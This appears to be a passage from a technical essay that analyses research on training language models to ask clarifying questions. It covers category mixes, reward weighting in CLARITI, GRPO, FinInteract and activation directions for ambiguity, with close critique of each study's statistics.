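This can't be the whole explanation, because there are too many counterexamples. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, models asked about only 64% of queries with an obvious slot to fill, such as the starting point of a journey to London. They asked about roughly 96% of vague goals, such as "Help me write a report", which have no single slot to fill. In the older test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse than chance at noticing missing times and places. No model scored above 12.5% on comparison rules, although programmers routinely ask how to break ties. Several of the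 models tested on tools' required parameters often failed to ask for them, even though these are especially obvious slots.

Orchid's results also fit the pattern poorly. On the BigCodeBench tasks, models located semantic ambiguities, which concern what the program should do, about twice as often as they located ambiguous words.

Another possible explanation, suggested by the agent benchmarks discussed earlier, is that models ask when they can't proceed. This accounts for the high scores on goals and knowledge gaps, and for the low ones on scope and journeys, where a general answer is easy to write. It may also explain the weather forecast result, since a model without live data can't give a forecast. But it doesn't explain the questions about decimal places, where a model could have picked a number, or why models asked about 83% of queries like "Recommend a good movie", which any of them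 could have answered.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. An agent would get the Berlin request without its recipient and one of two email tools. One tool would return an error without an address, and the other would send the revenue figures to the last address used, which is last quarter's mailing list. The missing recipient is equally obvious with both tools, but only the first keeps the agent from sending the email. If the agent asked for the recipient equally often with both, the better explanation would be that it asks because the gap is obvious. If it stopped asking when there was a default, the problem would be that it asks only when it can't proceed.

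## How the mix of categories changes what models learn

If a model handles one category badly, a developer can give it more practice by changing the category mix so that more episodes contain that kind of gap. Alternatively, the developer can keep the same episodes but give a larger reward for questions about that category.

A model learns from the category mix what information is likely to be missing. If most training requests lack a recipient, the model will probably learn to check for one first. It learns from the reward which gap to ask about when there are several. Suppose the Berlin request lacks both a recipient and a length, and the user will answer only one question. If a question about the recipient earns 1 point and a question about the length earns 0.3, the model should learn to ask about the recipient, even if missing lengths are more common.

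Extra reward may therefore do nothing in an episode with only one gap. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and each attempt affects training in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward, and *r̄* and *σᵣ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If only a question about the missing recipient earns anything, tripling its reward triples both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and *Aᵢ* stays the same. (Some versions leave out the division, so a larger reward does produce a larger update.) Extra reward also adds no variety. A model that sees only ten episodes about software versions may simply memorize them, whatever the reward.

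### Equal shares, natural frequency or effect on success

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) provide figures for comparing three ways to set the proportions. They trained CLARITI, a small model that reads a software issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and asks the user questions before a separate coding agent starts work. They examined 112 issues that expert annotators had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories.

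| Category | Example of what is missing | Equal shares | Natural frequency | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 16.7% | 39% | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 16.7% | 22% | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.7% | 2% | 16.3% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 16.7% | 7% | 14.3% |
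| Expected behavior | What the correct output looks like | 16.7% | 20% | 10.5% |
| External references | What a linked page says | 16.7% | 9% | 6.5% |

The natural frequencies are calculated from the paper's table, which gives the share of issues that lack each category. Those shares add up to 165% because an issue can lack more than one category. The last column is the paper's estimate of how much each category affects the coding agent's success.

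The choice of mix matters most for version and environment gaps. In 1,000 episodes with one gap each, a model would see about 167 version gaps if every category had an equal share, 163 if shares were proportional to each category's effect on success, and only 18 if shares matched natural frequency.

None of the three is obviously right. As with the two Annas, a gap's importance is how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm it does. By that measure, error information would get about 62% of the attention and version gaps about 1%. The best mix also depends on how many examples a model needs to learn each category, which neither column measures.

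The natural frequencies are also uncertain, because the paper contradicts itself about the two that matter most. In its table, error information is missing from 65% of issues and expected behavior from 33%, but these figures are reversed in two places in the text. The paper's claim that the most common gaps aren't the most important holds only if the text is right. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the most important, and implementation details are second in both frequency and importance. A natural mix would then already favor the right categories, except that it would contain very few version gaps. The appendix shows five of the annotated issues, but they don't settle the question, because four lack expected behavior and three lack error information.

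### Estimating each category's effect

To estimate the effects, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 mark which categories each of 500 issues contained. GPT-5 then wrote three incomplete versions of each issue, with different categories hidden at random. The researchers ran a coding agent on 700 of these versions. It solved 43.8% of the issues when they were complete and 23.7% when they were incomplete.

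They then fitted statistical models that predict success from which categories are visible, and divided the credit using Shapley values. The Shapley value of a category is the average improvement from revealing it, over every order in which the categories could be revealed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* categories, *S* is the set already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted success rate with *S* visible. Suppose an agent solves 20% of issues with neither the error message nor the version, 35% with only the error message, 25% with only the version, and 44% with both. Revealing the error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17. Revealing the version adds 5 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its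 value is 7. The two values add up to the full 24-point improvement.

This is a sensible way to share credit between gaps that interact, but the resulting weights are uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the order as a trend, not a statistically significant ranking.

The weights also partly reflect how often the researchers hid each category. They averaged the absolute size of each category's contribution over all 700 versions. In a linear model, where revealing a category changes the prediction by *β* and the category is visible in a share *p* of versions, that average is

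$$p\,(1-p)\,|\beta| + (1-p)\,p\,|\beta| = 2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

A category hidden half the time would score 0.5|*β*|, while an equally important one hidden a tenth of the time would score only 0.18|*β*|. Only one of their three model types was linear, but rarely hidden categories would probably score too low in the other two as well. Because the scores use absolute values, information that misled the agent would also count as important.

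The statistical models may not have predicted success very well either. The paper reports accuracy above 80%, compared with a baseline of 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if the agent solved 23.7% of the incomplete issues, that baseline would be 76.3%, because always predicting failure would be right that often.

### How CLARITI used the weights

CLARITI changes the rewards but not the category mix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples of good questions, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues. For each issue, the model wrote eight sets of questions, and a larger model scored each set on four measures:

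1. **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the incomplete issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity** is the share of questions that don't closely resemble others in the same set or in recent sets for other issues.
3. **Answerability** is the share of questions that the complete issue can answer.
4. **Task relevance** is the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about. Irrelevant questions count as zero.

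The final reward is the average of the four. A set that scores below one half on either of the first two measures gets zero on the later ones, so the model can't score well with, for example, easy questions that the user has already answered.

The paper prints two sets of weights for task relevance. The main-text weights match the last column of the table above, with expected behavior fifth. In the appendix, error information has a weight of 1.0, implementation details 0.6, version and environment 0.59, expected behavior 0.58, reproduction steps 0.42 and external references 0.23. The appendix weights fit the published relevance scores much better. Combining them with the share of CLARITI's questions in each category gives about 0.62, the score the paper reports. The main-text weights, rescaled so that error information is 1, give 0.55. Training therefore probably used weights that favored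 error information but barely distinguished the next three categories.

Even error information had only a modest advantage. If the model asks three questions, replacing one about the version with one about the error raises the final reward by (1.0 − 0.59) / 3 / 4, or about 0.03. Replacing a question the user can't answer with one they can answer raises it by 1 / 3 / 4, or about 0.08.

Because task relevance is an average, it also doesn't reward covering more gaps. A single question about the error scores 1.0, and adding a useful question about the version lowers the score to about 0.8. The share of hidden details recovered, which M R and colleagues used to score image descriptions, would go up with the second question.

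### What the category weights added

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete issues. They also trained one version without the answerability reward and another without the task relevance reward. The recovery figures are calculated from the published success rates.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Recovery | Questions per issue | Share answerable | Task relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
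| No questions | 22.4% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 9% | 1.5 | 38.2% | 0.583 |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 10% | 2.5 | 34.1% | 0.613 |
| CLARITI without task relevance | 32.0% | 50% | 2.2 | 39.0% | 0.596 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 75% | 3.0 | 37.3% | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 69% | 5.1 | 36.9% | 0.580 |
| Complete issue | 41.6% | 100% | – | – | – |

(The 88% that the paper reports is CLARITI's success rate as a share of the rate with complete issues, not its recovery.)

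CLARITI solved about as many issues as GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, with 41% fewer questions, so many of GPT-5's extra questions evidently weren't needed. Per issue, CLARITI asked about 50% more questions about errors than GPT-5 and fewer than half as many about everything else. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. The complete issue contained all three. One of GPT-5's four questions was whether the spaces were explicit in an intermediate file, and the complete issue didn't contain the answer.

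Removing the task relevance reward cut success from 36.8% to 32.0% (from 92 issues to 80). This is the most direct test of category weighting, but only weak evidence that the weights helped. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −4 to +13 points. Both versions attempted the same issues, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but 12 issues is still a small difference.

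The weights may not have caused the difference either. Without the task relevance reward, the model asked 2.2 questions per issue instead of 3.0, so it got fewer useful answers (about 0.9 per issue against 1.1). Removing the reward also removed the penalty for irrelevant questions, which has nothing to do with how the six categories rank. The average weight of the model's questions fell only from 0.622 to 0.596, about what would happen if one question in 16 asked about the version instead of the error. A change that small seems unlikely to account for a difference of 12 issues. The paper doesn't include an obvious control, which would keep all four rewards but give the six categories equal weight.

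The result without the answerability reward is also puzzling. That version got about as many useful answers as the version without task relevance, but it solved only 61 issues. The paper attributes this to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. But GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, asked 5.2 questions per issue, of which only 33.9% were answerable, and the agent still solved 74 issues. Some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs, since the paper gives a single result for each version.

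A developer building another kind of agent would have to estimate new weights, since an agent that sends emails doesn't need stack traces. The measure of success would also have to cover unstated rules, or a constraint such as the ban on customer names would get a weight near zero.

### When a category runs short of examples

A generated dataset can end up with a different category mix from the one its developer chose. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. For example, a question about Meta's 2023 operating income could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or to its Family of Apps segment ($62.87 billion). GPT-5 wrote the questions from published filings, with separate instructions for each category meant to keep it from drifting toward the easy ones. Even so, 157 of the 173 questions belong to two of the five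 categories.

| Category | What is unclear | Passages where it is the main ambiguity | Questions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity scope | The whole company or one segment | 905 | 94 |
| Metric definition | Standard or adjusted profit | 498 | 63 |
| Filing vintage | Original or restated figures | 264 | 0 |
| Temporal scope | Fiscal or calendar year | 150 | 7 |
| Recognition policy | Revenue counted at one moment or over time | 30 | 9 |

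The source material was the main constraint. GPT-5 classified only 11.5% of candidate passages as containing a usable ambiguity of the requested kind. A second step, which discarded questions that models could answer without the missing context, removed almost nothing. The 264 passages about filing vintage produced no questions, so better passages would probably have helped the rare categories more than better instructions. Paying for more generation wouldn't have solved the problem, although each accepted question cost only about $0.31.

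Wang and colleagues then used the benchmark to train Qwen3-4B on example conversations written by a larger model. Without a hint, the larger model nearly always asked about the most obvious ambiguity, usually the reporting period, and almost none of its examples asked about the right category. When the researchers gave it the category as a private hint, about 79% of its examples asked about the right one. They removed the hint before training, so Qwen3-4B was trained only on the resulting conversations.

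On 51 questions kept out of training, targeting rose from 25.0% to 68.6% after supervised fine-tuning, and two further stages of training barely changed it. The 25.0% seems to cover only the 28 questions on which the untrained model asked anything, which would be 7 well-targeted questions. The trained model asked every time and targeted the right category on 35, so the improvement over all 51 was probably from 14% to 69%. (The same base model scores 85% for targeting in the paper's main results. Those use a lenient measure that counts any mention of the right category, so the training experiment probably used a stricter one.)

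This comparison doesn't show that the category labels caused the improvement, because the baseline is the untrained model. A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the same number of example conversations from a teacher that wasn't given the category. The labels probably did matter, since a teacher without them rarely asked about the right thing, but fine-tuning on any examples might have improved targeting somewhat.

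The test also couldn't penalize asking too much, because every question in the benchmark is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues tried to teach the model when not to ask by including 7 examples without a clarifying question among 164. The model then began to answer without asking or even searching the filings, and its accuracy on metric questions fell from 60% to 2.5%. The study by He and colleagues described earlier had much better results with unambiguous examples, so the problem was probably how these few examples were written or used rather than the idea itself.

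### Some categories need more examples than others

The most useful evidence for choosing a mix comes from a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained models on one category at a time. They generated new training questions for each category and tested the models on held-out questions: 40 for entity scope, 40 for metric definition and 9 for recognition policy.

| | Entity scope | Metric definition | Recognition policy |
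|---|---|---|---|
| New training questions available | 99 | 76 | 36 |
| Targeting, before → after | 0% → 68% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
| How often the model asked, before → after | 40% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 67% → 100% |
| Correct answers, before → after | 32.5% → 22.5% | 15% → 60% | 11% → 11% |

Better targeting helped when a question could refer to more than one measure. For example, Workday's operating income grew 126.8% by the standard measure and 26% by an adjusted one, and a model can't know which the user wants without asking. Better targeting hurt with entity scope, where the model could often give the intended answer immediately. Asking first turned six of its correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only two. More practice in a category can therefore make a model worse at the task if it learns to ask unnecessarily.

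In a later round, the researchers added training questions in batches of about 30. After one batch, the model targeted entity scope on 88–93% of the test questions. For metric definition, one batch had no effect, but two raised targeting to 75%. Results for recognition policy ranged from 0% to 44% across runs.

If these results hold up, giving each category an equal share would waste examples. In a set of 90 questions with 30 from each category, the model would learn entity scope but might learn nothing about metric definition. Moving the 30 recognition questions to metric definition would probably teach it two categories instead of one. The natural mix would be even worse, because it has almost twice as many passages about entity scope as about metric definition, even though entity scope needs fewer.

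Wang and colleagues think that what a model learns about a category depends on how often that category is the main ambiguity in a passage rather than a secondary one. Entity scope is the main ambiguity in 92% of the passages where it might apply, metric definition in 48% and recognition policy in 4%. When a passage has a more obvious ambiguity, the model tends to ask about that instead. This explanation fits the results, but three categories are too few to confirm it. Recognition policy may instead have needed more than 36 examples, since metric definition needed about 60. Its questions were also poor. The researchers reviewed the nine in the benchmark and found that in most of them, neither answer was the total an ordinary reader would assume.

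### Balancing by number of questions

A developer can also balance episodes by how many questions they need. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, did this for conversations in a virtual shop, where a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The assistant can ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position before naming an item. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1, so the average reward is

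$$\bar{r} = (2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1) - 0.1\,\bar{q}$$

where *q̄* is the average number of questions.

Two thirds of the 11,082 real training conversations needed no clarifying question, and only 162 needed three. The researchers added synthetic conversations until there were equally many for each number of questions needed.

| Questions needed | Real conversations | Synthetic conversations | Total |
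|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,405 | 0 | 7,405 |
| 1 | 2,613 | 4,792 | 7,405 |
| 2 | 840 | 6,565 | 7,405 |
| 3 | 162 | 7,243 | 7,405 |

Each synthetic conversation keeps the text and scene of a real one but has a shorter list of items the customer might mean, with one of them chosen as the target. A program then worked out how many questions each new version needed. This creates rare cases without inventing any dialogue, but it means many of the 7,243 conversations needing three questions reuse the same text with different lists.

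A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.938 per conversation when fine-tuned on the balanced set and 0.908 when fine-tuned only on real conversations, although the two scores may come from different test sets. If both versions ask the same number of questions, a difference of 0.03 corresponds to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The gain could be much larger on conversations that need two or more questions, which make up only 232 of the 2,483 test conversations. If the whole gain came from those, accuracy on them would be about 16 points higher.

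But the improvement may have come from having more training data rather than from balance, because the synthetic conversations also increased the training set from about 11,000 to about 29,600. Khebour and Krishnaswamy could have separated the two effects by training on about 2,750 conversations from each group, for the same total as the real set.

Another of their results suggests that balanced data wasn't essential when a separate component decided when to stop asking. Their method, BACE, freezes the fine-tuned model and trains a small added component, using only real conversations, to choose between asking and answering. It also keeps a list of the items the customer could still mean. BACE scored 0.940 when it started from the model trained on the balanced set, and 0.945 after 2,000 conversations when it started from the one trained on real conversations.

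Two other reinforcement learning methods started from the balanced model, then trained on real conversations, of which about 9% need two or more questions. Both got worse at handling those conversations. With ArCHer, the share of conversations in which the model asked the right number of questions fell from 89.1% to 64.7% when two were needed, and from 66.7% to 34.2% when three or more were. With GRPO, one of five runs mostly stopped asking a second question. The scarcity of these conversations in the natural mix may have contributed to the loss, but it can't be the only cause, because BACE trained on the same conversations without such a loss. Since one GRPO run differed so much from the others, a single result for each version of CLARITI is also hard to interpret.

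All of these conversations involve referential ambiguity, so the study doesn't show how to balance different categories. None of the three studies compares equal shares of each category with their natural frequencies while keeping the number of episodes the same.

### Does practice in one category help with another?

The mix of categories matters less if practice on one category, such as missing recipients, also makes a model better at others, such as missing constraints. A developer could measure this by training a separate model on each category and testing every model on all of them. In FinInteract, Wang and colleagues trained these separate models but report targeting only for the category each one practiced.

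Their results suggest that a model learns to ask questions more easily than it learns what to ask about. After training on recognition policy, the model asked a question every time but never about the right thing, and it usually went back to asking about the reporting period or the entity. A model could therefore seem to transfer a skill to a new category when it had only become more likely to ask. The same doubt applies to Ellinger and Groh's result on words with several meanings.

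Researchers can also look for shared representations of ambiguity inside a model. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used the ambiguous sentences in AmbiEnt and their clear rewrites. For each type of ambiguity, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two sentences:

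$$\mathbf{v}_{c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\Bigl(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{\text{amb}}) - \mathbf{h}(x_i^{\text{clear}})\Bigr)$$

Here **h**(*x*) is the list of activations at one layer of the model for sentence *x*, and *N_c* is the number of pairs of type *c*. The result is a direction that points from clear sentences toward ambiguous ones. They found one such direction each for pragmatic, lexical, scope and syntactic ambiguity. Adding a direction to the activations made the model slightly more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, and the effect was stronger for sentences that were ambiguous.

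If two types of ambiguity shared a direction, training on one might affect the other. Overlap is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Nikas and colleagues don't include this comparison in their main results, but one of their examples hints at some overlap. When they added the syntactic direction while a model answered a question about the current Dalai Lama's date of birth, the output included the objection that several people have held the title. That objection concerns who the title refers to, not sentence structure, and it is unwarranted because the question specifies the current Dalai Lama.

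Even a large overlap would be only indirect evidence of transfer. The clear rewrites are often longer and more explicit than the originals, so all four directions might partly reflect wording rather than ambiguity. The researchers used the directions to improve a model's confidence estimates, but didn't test whether it asked better questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B while discouraging changes to its activations outside the space of the four directions. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this reduced the error in its confidence from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.127, and the same method with random directions reduced it to 0.136. The ambiguity directions helped, but most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself.

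FinInteract gives a more direct reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a question's category from a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.93 for recognition policy and about 0.77 for entity scope and metric definition. Yet recognition policy was the category the model failed to learn to ask about.
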